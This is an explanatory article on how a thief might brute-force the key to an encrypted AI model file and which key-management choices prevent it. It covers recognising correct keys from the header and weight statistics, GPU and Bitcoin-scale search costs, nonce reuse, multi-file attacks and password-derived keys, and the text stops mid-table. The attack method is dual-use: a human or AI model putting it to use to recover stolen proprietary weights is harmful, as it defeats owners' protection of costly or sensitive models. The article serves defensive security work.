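# Guessing the key to an encrypted AI model file, and the key management that prevents it

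## Encrypted model files and how a guessed key is tested

An encrypted model file holds a trained AI model in scrambled form. Anyone who gets the file can copy it, but only someone with the right secret value, the key, can turn it back into a working model. Companies encrypt model files because training costs a great deal and anyone who copies an unencrypted file has the whole model. In *CryptoTensors*, a proposal for an encrypted file format, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) sort the models that companies keep closed into two groups. The first contains large general models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, whose owners want to protect what they spent on training. The second contains public models that developers have adapted with private data from fields such as healthcare, law and finance. These models are often sensitive because the data is.

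A thief who has copied an encrypted file still needs the key. The most obvious way to find it is to try one key after another until the file opens, which cryptographers call a key search, or brute force. The difficulty depends on how many keys are plausible and how much computation each try takes.

### What a model file contains

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model combines with its input to produce an answer. A language model has billions of them, arranged in tables called tensors. To load the model, a program needs each tensor's starting position, its number of rows and columns, and the encoding of its numbers. Most file formats put this information in a header at the front of the file.

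One of the most widely used formats is safetensors, from Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of models. According to its documentation, the first eight bytes of a file hold a whole number, N, the length of the header. The next N bytes are the header, which is JSON text and must begin with an opening brace. Each entry in the header gives a tensor's name, the type of its numbers, its shape, and the positions in the data where it begins and ends. The rest of the file holds the weights, one tensor after another without gaps. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 tensor of 16-bit numbers has an entry with that shape and two positions 33,554,432 bytes apart. The safetensors library rejects headers above 100 MB.

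Most of these rules make loading fast and safe. They matter for key search because a searcher can check each one.

The weights have a regular structure too. Most current language models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The exponent determines which two powers of two the number's magnitude lies between, and the mantissa places it within that range. At two bytes per weight, the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 812 GB, according to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compressing such models.

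### What encryption does to the file

The usual cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. It takes a block of 128 bits (16 bytes) and a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and returns a block of the same size that looks random to anyone without the key. A model file is far longer than one block, so software also needs a mode of operation, a method for applying the cipher to longer data. *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023) reviews the modes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends. Two of them, counter mode and Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), suit large files particularly well.

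In counter mode, the software uses the key to encrypt a running counter instead of the file itself. This produces a stream of random-looking blocks, which the software combines with the blocks of the file by exclusive or (XOR), an operation that flips a bit of the file wherever the stream has a one. Applying the same stream again flips the bits back, so encryption and decryption are the same procedure. Two files under the same key must not get the same stream, so the software starts each file's counter from a different value. It builds that value from a nonce, a number it uses only once with that key, often called an initialization vector (IV) in standards. The nonce need not be secret, and it is usually stored next to the encrypted data because the rightful user needs both it and the key to decrypt the file.

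If two files share both a key and a nonce, an attacker can break the encryption without searching for the key. Mouha and Dworkin explain that someone who knows the contents at one place can use a simple XOR to recover everything else encrypted with the same counter values. If a company encrypted a public model and its own adapted version this way, anyone who copied both encrypted files and downloaded the public model could recover the adapted one.

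Another weakness of counter mode is that it doesn't detect changes to the file. Flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted one. In an ordinary small bfloat16 weight, changing the top bit of the exponent from zero to one multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, closes this gap. It encrypts data as counter mode does, but also computes an authentication tag of at most 128 bits from the key and the encrypted data. The software stores this tag with the file and computes it again on decryption. If the two tags differ, the key is wrong or somebody has altered the data. GCM's security depends strongly on the length of the tag and on never repeating a nonce, as NIST (2023) noted when it announced a revision of the GCM standard. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) confirms that the revised standard will drop tags shorter than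 96 bits.

GCM also has a size limit that large models exceed. The nonce normally takes up 96 of the counter's 128 bits. The remaining 32 bits can number about 4.3 billion blocks, or 69 GB of data, so a 141 GB model must be encrypted in at least three pieces, each with its own nonce and tag. The CryptoTensors format gives every encrypted tensor its own key, nonce and tag, and leaves the header readable.

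### When a key search succeeds

The case for worrying about key search, or for not worrying, rests on four premises. A search recovers the model if:

1. the searcher has a copy of the encrypted file;
2. the searcher knows the method of encryption;
3. the searcher can tell the right key from a wrong one;
4. the searcher can afford the number of candidate keys times the cost of trying each.

A defender has to defeat only one of these, but several of them offer much less protection than they seem to.

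Encryption is meant to protect a model file even after somebody has copied it, so a defence that relies on nobody having a copy defeats the purpose of encryption. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume an adversary who has the whole file, can inspect it with any available tool, and lacks only the keys.

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. Keeping the encryption method secret might force an attacker to consider a thousand possible methods, making the search a thousand times as long, but adding ten random bits to the key is easier and has about the same effect. The method is also hard to keep secret, because decryption software has to be present wherever the model runs, and anyone who obtains that software can study it. If the method leaks, the company has to rewrite the software and distribute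 it again, whereas it can replace a leaked key in an afternoon.

An encrypted file can't lock someone out after a handful of wrong keys, as an online account might after wrong passwords. Account lockouts depend on a server that counts the attempts, slows them down and keeps a log. Someone with a copy of the file can test keys on their own machines, where no server can do any of this. They can also divide the list of keys among many machines and search them all at once. Mouha and Dworkin draw this contrast between forging an authentication tag and searching for a key. A forger who guesses at a tag needs the device that holds the key to check each guess, whereas an exhaustive key search can run offline once the searcher has a small number of blocks in both plain and encrypted form.

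Nor can the owner do much after the theft. A new key protects new copies, while the stolen copy stays under the old one, and the thief can keep it until hardware becomes cheaper. (The model will probably lose value in the meantime, which is some comfort.)

A key of *k* random bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and a searcher who tries them one by one finds the right one about halfway through on average. But people and programs often make keys in ways that leave far fewer plausible values, so a key's length is a poor guide to its effective strength, which is the work, in bits, of finding the key as someone actually made it. If a program derives a 256-bit key from one of a billion equally likely passwords, a searcher has a billion candidates to try, and the effective strength is about 30 bits plus whatever the slowness of the derivation adds.

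### Recognising the right key

AES accepts any key of the right length and returns 16 bytes. It gives no error for a wrong key, so the searcher has to judge each guess by its output.

The first block of a fully encrypted safetensors file is usually enough to test a guessed key. It contains the eight-byte header length and the first eight characters of the header. The header can be at most 100 MB, so its length fits into 27 bits and the other 37 bits of the length field must be zero. The ninth byte must be an opening brace, which fixes eight more bits. A wrong key produces all 45 of these bits by chance about once in 35 trillion tries, so the first block will almost certainly eliminate every wrong password in a list of a billion. With a much longer list, some wrong keys will pass this test, but the following blocks eliminate them because the header repeats the same few words ("dtype", "shape",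 "data_offsets") for every tensor. The positions in the header must also add up to the size of the file, which the searcher can see.

Sometimes the searcher knows much more than this, because a company that adapts a public model without renaming or reshaping its tensors produces a header almost identical to the public one. Each fully known block gives the searcher 128 bits to check a guessed key against. For a random 256-bit key, the longest AES uses, one known block would still leave about 2¹²⁸ wrong keys that fit, two would leave about one, and a third would almost certainly rule out any that remained.

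The GCM tag lets a searcher test a key without knowing anything about the file's contents. A wrong key matches a 128-bit tag with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, so for any list of candidates short enough to search, one match identifies the key. Checking a tag means processing all the data it covers, up to 69 GB, so it is much faster to decrypt a block or two first and use the tag to confirm a promising candidate. Authenticated encryption therefore helps a thief slightly, but the correct key is easy to recognize without the tag. A company that left the tag out would lose the ability to detect altered weights and gain almost no protection against a search.

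Because a guessed key can be tested on one block, a huge file takes about as little work to test as a small one. In counter mode and in GCM, decrypting a block requires only the key, the nonce and the block's position, and nothing from the rest of the file. Each try consists of preparing AES with the candidate key, encrypting one counter value and XORing 16 bytes. The 812 GB Llama model contains about 51 billion blocks and the 16 GB version about one billion, but the test uses one block in either case. Decrypting blocks independently is also useful to engineers because it lets software load only the parts of a file it needs. Hugging Face reports that partial loading cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open model, on eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. An encrypted format that required decrypting the whole file first would lose that benefit. A defender who wants each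 try to take more computation therefore has to add that computation before decryption, in the step that produces the key.

### Files without a header

A company might respond by removing the header and the tag and encrypting only the weights, which would leave the searcher no brace or zeros to look for. A model's weights look like noise when printed, and so does the output of a wrong key. Could the searcher decrypt the model without noticing?

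The answer depends on how evenly the bits of real weights are distributed, which compression research has measured in detail. Zhang and colleagues examined the weights of several language models in bfloat16 and calculated the entropy of each part, a measure of how many bits of information it carries. The sign and mantissa together take up eight bits and carry nearly that much information. The exponent also takes up eight bits but carries only about 2.6, and only around 40 of its 256 possible values occur. Each weight therefore carries about 10.6 bits of information in 16 bits of storage. Their compressed format, DFloat11, stores 15 models at an average of 10.87 to 11.49 bits per weight and restores every bit of the originals, which would be impossible if the weights carried much more than 11 bits each.

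Later measurements gave similar results. *ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 2.57 to 2.74 bits in the exponents of three models, one each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Across 3,875 weight matrices from four model families, it found that a band of seven adjacent exponent values covers 97.1% of the weights on average. This is because weights cluster around zero in something like a bell curve, so most of them lie within a few powers of two of each other. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculated that numbers from an exact bell curve carry 10.464 bits each when rounded to bfloat16, and measured 2.58 to 2.70 bits in the exponents of a model with eight billion weights. Outsiders cannot measure the weights of a closed model, but the uneven spread of exponent values comes from the general shape of the distribution, so it would be surprising if a closed model stored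 in bfloat16 lacked it.

A wrong key gives a very different picture. Its output is close to uniform, so a band of seven exponent values out of 256 catches only 2.7% of the numbers. One AES block holds eight weights. With the right key, nearly all eight fall within the band, and with a wrong key usually none does. Suppose a block passes when at least six of its eight weights fall within the band. If the weights are independent of each other, the right key passes about 999 times in 1,000 and a wrong key about once in 90 million. The searcher may not know in advance where the band lies, but there are only 250 possible positions, and a couple of extra weights make up for that. (The same contrast lets researchers who survey mobile apps judge from a file's entropy whether the model inside is encrypted.)

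Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced a general measure called the unicity distance in 1949. It is the amount of encrypted data at which, on average, only one key still gives a plausible result. It equals the number of key bits divided by the redundancy per symbol, which is the number of bits a symbol takes up minus the number of bits of information it carries.

Decrypting *n* model weights with a wrong key gives 16*n* random bits, one of 2¹⁶ⁿ equally likely results. If each weight carries 11 bits of information, only about 2¹¹ⁿ of those results look like real weights, so a wrong key passes with a probability of about 2⁻⁵ⁿ. With 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, the expected number of wrong keys that pass falls to one when 5*n* equals 256, so *n* is about 51. Fifty-one weights take up 102 bytes, or roughly one eight-billionth of the Llama file. With the lower figure of 10.6 bits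 of information per weight, *n* is slightly smaller.

| Candidate keys | Data needed at 11 bits per weight | Data needed at 10.6 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 8 weights, 16 bytes | 7 weights, 15 bytes |
| 2¹²⁸ | 26 weights, 51 bytes | 24 weights, 47 bytes |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 51 weights, 102 bytes | 47 weights, 95 bytes |

These are averages, so a careful searcher would check somewhat more data. Each further weight reduces the number of wrong keys that pass by a factor of about 32, so checking one more AES block leaves practically no doubt that a key is correct. The calculation also treats the weights as unrelated. Any pattern among them would add redundancy and shorten the distance.

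Removing the header therefore makes the searcher check a few blocks where one might have been enough, and for a list of a trillion candidates one block is still roughly enough. The unicity distance does not measure the work of finding the key. A random 256-bit key is the only one that fits 102 bytes of a model, but the searcher would still have to find it among 2²⁵⁶ candidates. The size of that search protects the defender, even though the searcher could recognise the right key.

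Smaller number formats remove some of the redundancy, but not all of it. *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) cites a result by Yang and colleagues, who compressed 8-bit weights without loss by up to 26.9%. At 26.9%, each weight has about 2.2 redundant bits, so testing a guessed 256-bit key takes about 119 weights, or 119 bytes. Models that compress less well would need more. Compressing the weights before encrypting them removes more redundancy, but in practice some remains. In LCT, for instance, Zhu and colleagues store the exponents of a model's attention layers in 3.125 bits each, around half a bit more than their entropy. A 256-bit key would then need about 500 weights, or 700 bytes, which is still a trivial amount of data.

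With one kind of encryption, the one-time pad, a searcher cannot tell whether a guessed key is right. The key is random and as long as the file, so every possible file of that length corresponds to some key. But the owner of an 812 GB model would need an 812 GB key, and would have to keep that safe instead.

### Getting the weights without a key search

Key search is one of several ways to obtain a model, and a key that resists it may do nothing against the others.

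Breaking AES would mean finding a flaw that reveals the key or the file's contents with much less work than trying every key. No published attack of this kind is close to practical. Mistakes in using the cipher are a more realistic danger, and the standard example is repeating a nonce.

A competitor can also copy a running model by sending it a large number of questions and training a new model on the replies. This requires access to the service but not to the file, so encrypting the file does not prevent it. The result is usually an imitation, whereas a successful key search yields the exact weights.

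The weights may also be readable in memory. Ordinary processors calculate with plain numbers, so software has to decrypt the weights before the model can run, and someone who controls the machine may be able to copy them, or the key, at that point. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist but are extremely slow. Zhu and colleagues note in the CryptoTensors paper that even a model of about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, takes several minutes for a single pass when everything stays encrypted.

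## Key length and the cost of trying every key

If a company picks an *n*-bit key at random, a searcher needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ tries on average, half of the 2ⁿ possible keys. The average time is

time = 2ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (keys tried per second)

Each extra bit in the key doubles the time needed to try every key, and doubling the speed of the hardware cancels one extra bit. Luck is unlikely to shorten the search much, because a searcher who can try a tenth of the keys has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the right one.

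The rate depends on the hardware. Graphics cards suit key search because their thousands of small processors can each try a different key without exchanging data. Tezcan and Leander (2025), in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*, list a rate of about 27 billion AES-128 keys a second for one Nvidia RTX 4090, a card made for computer games. They also consider a cluster of 2,400 such cards, a size that a searcher could plausibly rent. The table below applies the formula to both.

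| Unknown key bits | Average tries | One card | 2,400 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 21 seconds | 9 milliseconds |
| 56 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 days | 9 minutes |
| 64 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 11 years | 40 hours |
| 80 | 6.0 × 10²³ | 715,000 years | 300 years |
| 128 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²⁰ years | 8 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 256 | 5.8 × 10⁷⁶ | 7 × 10⁵⁸ years | 3 × 10⁵⁵ years |

AES keys are at least 128 bits long, so the first four rows describe AES keys in which only the listed number of bits are unpredictable. The last row uses the AES-128 rate. A 256-bit key makes each try perhaps 40% slower, because AES then runs 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, but this difference is unimportant on a scale of 10⁵⁸ years.

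Other cards and ciphers give similar results. *Efficient GPU Parallel Implementation and Optimization of ARIA for Counter and Exhaustive Key Search Modes* reports a key search on ARIA, a Korean cipher with the same block size as AES, at 1,366 gigabits a second on an RTX 4080. At 128 bits per try, that is 10.7 billion keys a second. At 10 billion keys a second, one card takes an average of about 55 seconds to find a 40-bit key and 42 days to find a 56-bit key.

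### Export keys and the 1998 DES machine

For much of the 1990s, many people relied on keys that one card can now find in under a minute. The US government regulated encryption under arms control and generally let companies export it only with 40-bit keys, so the international versions of web browsers had an effective key strength of 40 bits. In January 1996 Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and five other cryptographers estimated that a $400 programmable chip could find such a key in five hours, for about eight cents per key. A year later a graduate student at Berkeley solved a public 40-bit challenge within hours.

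Banks and other companies inside the United States mostly used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government-approved cipher from the 1970s with a 56-bit key. Critics said from the beginning that the key was too short. Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated in 1977 that a $20 million machine with a million chips would find a DES key in about 12 hours. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, disputed such claims and put the time at "something like 91 years".

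The argument ended in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, announced that it had built a DES search machine in less than a year for under $250,000. The machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second and won a public contest after 56 hours. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers.

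Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* describes the machine, which had 27 circuit boards in six recycled computer cabinets. The boards held over 1,800 custom chips, each with 24 search units that worked through separate ranges of keys. When the machine found the key, more than 37,000 units were running and testing a combined 92 billion keys a second, or about 2.5 million each. The machine could find the key without a copy of the original message. Each chip held a list of the byte values that could appear in the message, such as the letters, digits and punctuation of ordinary text, and its units discarded any key whose output contained other bytes. A PC then applied stricter tests to the few remaining keys. A searcher could filter guesses at a model file's key in the same way, by checking whether the decrypted values fall within the narrow range of exponents found in real weights.

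At 92 billion tries a second, the formula gives an average of 4.5 days to find a 56-bit key. *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives the same figure for the machine. EFF was rather lucky to finish in 56 hours, after trying only about a quarter of the keys. Most of the money had gone into research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

### What short keys cost to search today

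An RTX 4090 tries about 16.5 billion DES keys a second, so six of these cards would outpace the EFF machine. A single card takes 25 days on average, or about 610 hours, to find a DES key. It takes 370 hours to find an AES key with 56 unknown bits, because the card handles AES faster. At an assumed rental price of 50 cents an hour, a 56-bit search costs about $300 for DES and $190 for AES, and these costs scale with the rental price.

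Finding a key can be cheaper still when someone has already done most of the computation. In January 2026 the security firm Mandiant released precomputed tables for an outdated Windows login protocol based on DES. *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1* (Losby, 2026) explains that the tables let anyone recover a key in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. But they work only where the protocol has encrypted one particular known value, so they don't help with a file that encrypts anything else.

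Experts disagree about whether searching for a 64-bit key is practical. A paper by Tezcan and Leander examined KASUMI, a cipher that protects mobile phone traffic on older networks. KASUMI takes a 128-bit key, but for compatibility with earlier equipment those networks fill it with the same 64-bit key twice. A search on 2,400 RTX 4090 graphics cards would find the key in about 19 hours on average and 38 at most. Schneier wrote in *Improvements in Brute Force Attacks* (2025) that none of the paper's attacks was practical yet and that they might never be. Tezcan replied under the post that 38 hours on 2,400 cards seemed "pretty practical" to him.

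Tezcan's argument is stronger for model files. Finding an AES key with 64 unknown bits takes about 96,000 card-hours on average, which costs $48,000 at the assumed rental price. That is a lot to spend on decrypting one phone call, but very little compared with the many millions spent training a model.

Searching for an 80-bit key is impractical with graphics cards. Tezcan and Leander calculate that trying every such key in the TETRA radio system, which police and military forces use, would require 1.36 million RTX 4090s running for a year. A 96-bit key for SPECK, a cipher used in radio tags, would require 22 billion cards. They still warn that devices built today with such keys may not be secure around 2050.

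### The largest computation people pay for

A searcher with enough money would build special chips instead of using graphics cards, which are general-purpose machines. The Bitcoin network gives some idea of what such chips can do. Bitcoin miners compete for payments by repeatedly computing a hash, a kind of fingerprint of a piece of data, with slightly different inputs until one result falls below a set threshold. They use chips that can do nothing else. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the network averaged 1,038 quintillion hashes a second between 14 and 27 November 2026. Cook (2026), in *bitcoin mining difficulty*, gives about the same figure, 10²¹ a second, for February. Trying AES keys at that rate would take about 39 billion RTX 4090s.

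Mining chips can't test AES keys, but Bitcoin mining shows how many simple cryptographic operations people can perform when there is enough money in it. Miners earned about $17.2 billion in 2025, according to The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025).

By this measure, 80-bit keys look weak. The network computes about 2⁷⁹ hashes for each block of transactions, roughly every ten minutes, which is as many operations as an average search for an 80-bit key. Miners earned around $330,000 per block in 2025. If somebody built AES search chips as efficient as mining chips, finding an 80-bit key might therefore cost a few hundred thousand dollars, plus the cost of designing the chips. With a thousandth of the Bitcoin network's capacity, the search would take about a week. The 1996 group recommended keys of at least 90 bits to last 20 years. Thirty years later, an average 90-bit search would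 take a week on hardware equivalent to the whole network.

If the Bitcoin mining network could test keys as fast as it computes hashes, it would take 5.2 billion years on average to find a 128-bit key. A year of searching would have about a one in ten billion chance of finding the key. At miners' 2025 revenue, the average search would cost around $90 quintillion, several hundred thousand times the world's yearly economic output.

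A thief who kept the file and waited for guessing to get cheaper would be waiting until long after the model was obsolete. Even if the price of trying a key halved every two years, which is optimistic for the thief, it would be 96 years before a 128-bit search cost as little as an 80-bit search does now.

Tezcan and Leander cite NIST's recommendation of at least 112 bits for symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, and at least 128 bits for keys in use after 2030. The Bitcoin network would take about 79,000 years on average to find a 112-bit key, so the 128-bit minimum provides a margin for the future. A company that encrypts a model today may well still be using the file in 2031, so it should start with a 128-bit key.

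### Attacks faster than trying every key

These figures are for trying each key separately. A slightly faster method exists for AES, called the biclique attack, which cryptographers published in 2011. It still goes through all the keys, but shares parts of the AES computation among groups of them. It needs work equal to about 2¹²⁶ AES computations against AES-128, compared with 2¹²⁸ for a complete search, and about 2²⁵⁴ against AES-256. On hardware at Bitcoin's rate, this would shorten a complete 128-bit search from 10 billion years to 2.8 billion.

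The thief could not use that saving, because the 2011 attack on AES-128 requires 2⁸⁸ blocks of the attacker's choosing, processed with the secret key. The 812 GB Llama file contains fewer than 2³⁶ blocks, and the thief can choose none of them. Later versions of the attack need less data but save hardly any more time. Much faster attacks on AES-256 exist, but they work only if the owner encrypts data under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen, which cannot happen if the owner generates each key independently at random. NIST still rates AES-128 at 128 bits of security.

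### Many files at once

A thief who holds many files encrypted under different keys can save more work. Suppose the files all begin with the same known block, such as the start of a public model's header, and their owner started every counter from the same value. XORing the known block with its encrypted form in each file gives the thief AES's output for that counter value under that file's key. The thief lists these outputs, then encrypts the counter value once under each guessed key and looks for the result in the list, so a single encryption tests the guess against every file.

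With *M* files, the first match comes after about 2ⁿ ÷ *M* tries. A single RTX 4090 would find one of the keys to a million files under 80-bit keys in about 17 months, ignoring the time for the lookups. With 128-bit keys, which Apple's Core ML software uses for models inside apps, hardware at Bitcoin's rate would take about 10,000 years to find one key among a million files and about ten years among a billion.

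The thief can't choose which file opens first. This limits the attack when the files hold different models, but a company may also encrypt the same model under a separate key for each customer or device. Finding any one of those keys then unlocks the model, so the search gets easier as the company distributes more copies.

An attacker with many target files can also do part of the work in advance. For 2³² files encrypted under 128-bit keys, a known method takes 2⁹⁶ steps of one-time preparation, then 2⁸⁰ steps to find each new key. It also needs tables with 2⁵⁶ entries, which at 16 bytes each take up more than an exabyte (a million terabytes). Mandiant's tables use the same principle against a much shorter key.

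Both methods depend on the same input being encrypted under every key. A company can prevent this by choosing a random nonce for each file, so that the counter values differ and an encryption that tests one file cannot be used to test the others. This precaution is easy to overlook, because a developer who uses each key only once does not need to worry about repeating a nonce under the same key, and might reasonably start every counter at zero. Using 256-bit keys also solves the problem, since even a billion files would take only 30 bits off the search. NIST's minimum key lengths do not depend on how many files a company encrypts, so the choice to use longer keys is up to the company.

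### Quantum search

A quantum computer could in principle search with far fewer steps. Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, starts with all possible keys in superposition, a combined state in which one operation acts on all of them together. Reading out the result at this point would yield a random key. Each step raises the probability of reading out the right key, and for an n-bit key, success is close to certain after about 0.79 × 2ⁿᐟ² steps. A 128-bit key would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, so people often say that a quantum computer would reduce 128 bits of security to 64. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can search blindly with substantially fewer steps.

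But a 64-bit search on graphics cards is practical because 2,400 cards finish it 2,400 times as fast as one. The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, since each works on the state that the previous one produced. A quantum computer that could complete a million steps a second, each including an AES computation, would need about 460,000 years to find a 128-bit key. Dividing the keys among *M* machines makes the search only √*M* times as fast, so finishing within a year would take about 210 billion quantum computers, the square of 460,000.

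NIST advises that AES-128 will probably remain secure for decades, with the difficulty of running Grover's algorithm in parallel as one of its reasons, and it does not ask users to double their key lengths. The NSA is more cautious and requires AES-256 for classified systems. (Quantum computers would be far more dangerous to the public-key methods that some companies use to encrypt the data key.)

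A random 128-bit key with a random nonce is enough for a model file, since none of these objections makes the key feasible to guess. A 256-bit key is still hard to argue against, because it makes decryption only somewhat slower and makes even the billion-file attack hopeless.

### What a longer key cannot fix

If a single file is encrypted with a random key, anybody with a good graphics card can search all 56-bit keys, and a company or criminal group with tens of thousands of dollars can search all 64-bit keys. An 80-bit key is probably safe from a thief with rented graphics cards but not from a government that builds its own chips. An average search for a 96-bit key would take more than a year on hardware equivalent to the whole Bitcoin network, and searching for a 112-bit key is infeasible.

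The cost of trying every key depends on how many keys the owner might actually have used, which can be far fewer than the key length suggests. The old phone networks gave KASUMI a 128-bit key with only 64 bits of strength. TEA1, one of the TETRA ciphers, is a worse example because it is designed to compress its 80-bit key to 32 bits. One graphics card could try 2³² AES keys in under a fifth of a second.

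The same can happen with AES-256. Suppose a program calculates its key, in negligible time, from a secret with only 2⁴⁰ possible values. With a 128-bit key, one card finds the secret in about 21 seconds on average. If the company switches to a 256-bit key but keeps the same secret, there are still 2⁴⁰ candidates and each takes about 40% longer to test, so the search takes 29 seconds.

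## Keys made from passwords

Passwords are a common source of such weak keys. AES-256 takes a key of exactly 32 bytes, so the software has to convert a password of eight or twelve characters to that length. It may pad the password, for instance with zeros, or hash it with a function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes that look random.

Neither method adds any uncertainty. The procedure is fixed because the rightful user must get the same key from the same password every time. A searcher who knows the procedure can convert likely passwords into keys one by one and test each key on the file, so a 256-bit key made from one of a billion passwords has an effective strength of only about 30 bits.

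Suppose an engineer encrypts a model file with a key made by hashing a password of eight random lower-case letters once with SHA-256. There are 26⁸ such passwords, about 209 billion, which is 37.6 bits. Hashing each password makes a guess slower than trying an AES key directly, so 10 billion passwords a second is a reasonable estimate for an RTX 4090. At that rate, the card would try them all in about 21 seconds.

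If the engineer had instead drawn six random words from a list of 7,776, there would be 2.2 × 10²³ possibilities, or 77.5 bits, and the same card would need 700,000 years to try them all. The list has 6⁵ words, so five rolls of a die pick one. Six words are easier to remember than 13 random characters drawn from upper- and lower-case letters and digits, which would be about as strong.

### Trying likely passwords first

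These figures hold only for passwords generated with dice or a random number generator. When people choose their own, some passwords are thousands of times as likely as others, and a searcher tries the likeliest first. The usual measures of unpredictability then give different results. Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely password, p₂ that of the next, and so on.

- Shannon entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, the average information in a password, in bits.
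- Min-entropy is −log₂ p₁, which depends only on the most likely password.
- The expected number of guesses is Σ i·pᵢ, the average position of the right password when the searcher works down the list.

For a password of eight random letters, the measures all agree. Both entropies are 37.6 bits, and the searcher needs 104 billion guesses on average, half the number of possible passwords.

Suppose half the engineers at a company each pick one of 1,024 equally popular passwords, and the other half use random 128-bit secrets. A thief who has copied one model file can try all 1,024 common passwords in a fraction of a second, with an even chance of opening the file. Yet the Shannon entropy of a password at this company is 70 bits, and the expected number of guesses is about 2¹²⁶, so by either measure an attack looks hopeless. Both averages are high only because of the random secrets, which no thief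 would try to guess.

The min-entropy here is 11 bits, and it is the safest of these measures for a defender to rely on. If the min-entropy is *h*, a thief who makes *n* guesses succeeds with a probability of at most *n* × 2⁻ʰ, whatever order they guess in. But min-entropy can be too pessimistic. If one engineer in a hundred uses the company's name as a password, the min-entropy is below 7 bits even if the other 99 choose well. The chance of success after every number of guesses would describe the risk more fully, but defenders seldom have the data to calculate it.

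### How a key derivation function works

Once someone has chosen a weak password, the defender can only make each guess slower. A password-based key derivation function does this because it is designed to turn a password into a key slowly.

Besides the password, the function takes a salt, a random value that the software generates for each file, usually 16 bytes long. The software stores the salt unencrypted with the file because the rightful user needs it to compute the key again. The salt prevents a thief from reusing work across files, though it doesn't slow a search for one file's password. Without salts, the thief could convert a billion common passwords into keys once and test them on every stolen file that uses the same method. With a different salt in each file, the thief has to repeat that slow conversion for each one.

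The function then repeats a calculation many times. In PBKDF2, an older function that is still very common, the repeated step is HMAC, a standard way of hashing data together with a secret. For a key of up to 32 bytes and *c* iterations, with SHA-256 as the hash, PBKDF2 computes

U₁ = HMAC(password, salt and block number)

U₂ = HMAC(password, U₁), and so on up to U_c

key = U₁ ⊕ U₂ ⊕ … ⊕ U_c

where ⊕ is XOR. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a searcher cannot shorten a single guess by dividing it among processors. They can still make thousands of separate guesses side by side.

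With 600,000 iterations, each guess takes 600,000 times as much computation as with one. Since log₂ 600,000 is 19.2, this adds about 19 bits to the effective strength of any password. A card that runs 10 billion iterations a second can test only about 17,000 passwords a second.

| Iterations | Bits added | A billion common passwords | Eight random letters | Six random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
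| 1 | 0 | 0.1 seconds | 21 seconds | 700,000 years |
| 5,000 | 12.3 | 8 minutes | 29 hours | 3.5 billion years |
| 100,100 | 16.6 | 2.8 hours | 24 days | 70 billion years |
| 600,000 | 19.2 | 17 hours | 145 days | 420 billion years |
| 10,000,000 | 23.3 | 12 days | 6.6 years | 7 trillion years |

The times show how long one card would take to try everything in the column. At a slightly lower rate of 10,000 guesses a second, the eight-letter search would take about 240 days.

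The engineer's eight letters now have an effective strength of 56.8 bits, barely more than a DES key. A cluster of 2,400 cards could try every eight-letter combination in an hour and a half, for about $1,700 at 50 cents per card-hour. Six random words have an effective strength of 96.7 bits, and searching every combination would take years even on a machine on the scale of the Bitcoin network.

Strengthening the password is more effective than adding iterations. Doubling the iteration count adds one bit and doubles the owner's wait. Another random letter adds 4.7 bits and another random word adds 12.9, without slowing decryption.

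### Making each guess use memory

PBKDF2 needs almost no memory, so a graphics card can use all its thousands of processors to test passwords at once. Specialised chips would do better still, as they already do for Bitcoin's hash, which is SHA-256 applied twice.

Newer functions make each guess use a lot of memory, which costs an attacker about as much as it costs the owner. scrypt, which Colin Percival published in 2009, first fills a large table with values computed from the password and salt. It then reads the table in an order that depends on the results so far. An attacker who doesn't store the whole table has to recompute the missing parts whenever the function reads them. *The scrypt key derivation function*, from Percival's backup company Tarsnap, puts the cost of attacking scrypt with custom hardware at 20,000 times that of attacking PBKDF2, if each function takes the owner five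 seconds to run. The estimate is for 2009 hardware and comes from scrypt's inventor, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

Argon2id won an open competition for password hashing functions in 2015. It fills a table in memory, then passes over it again as many times as the user chooses. During the first half of the first pass, it reads from positions that do not depend on the password, so another program on the same machine learns less by watching its memory use. docs.rs' *argon2 0.5.3*, the documentation for a Rust implementation, lists the settings: memory in kibibytes (units of 1,024 bytes), number of iterations, degree of parallelism, and output length, which is 32 bytes for an AES-256 key.

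OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for developers, recommends these settings for storing login passwords:

| Function | Work for each guess | Memory for each guess | OWASP setting |
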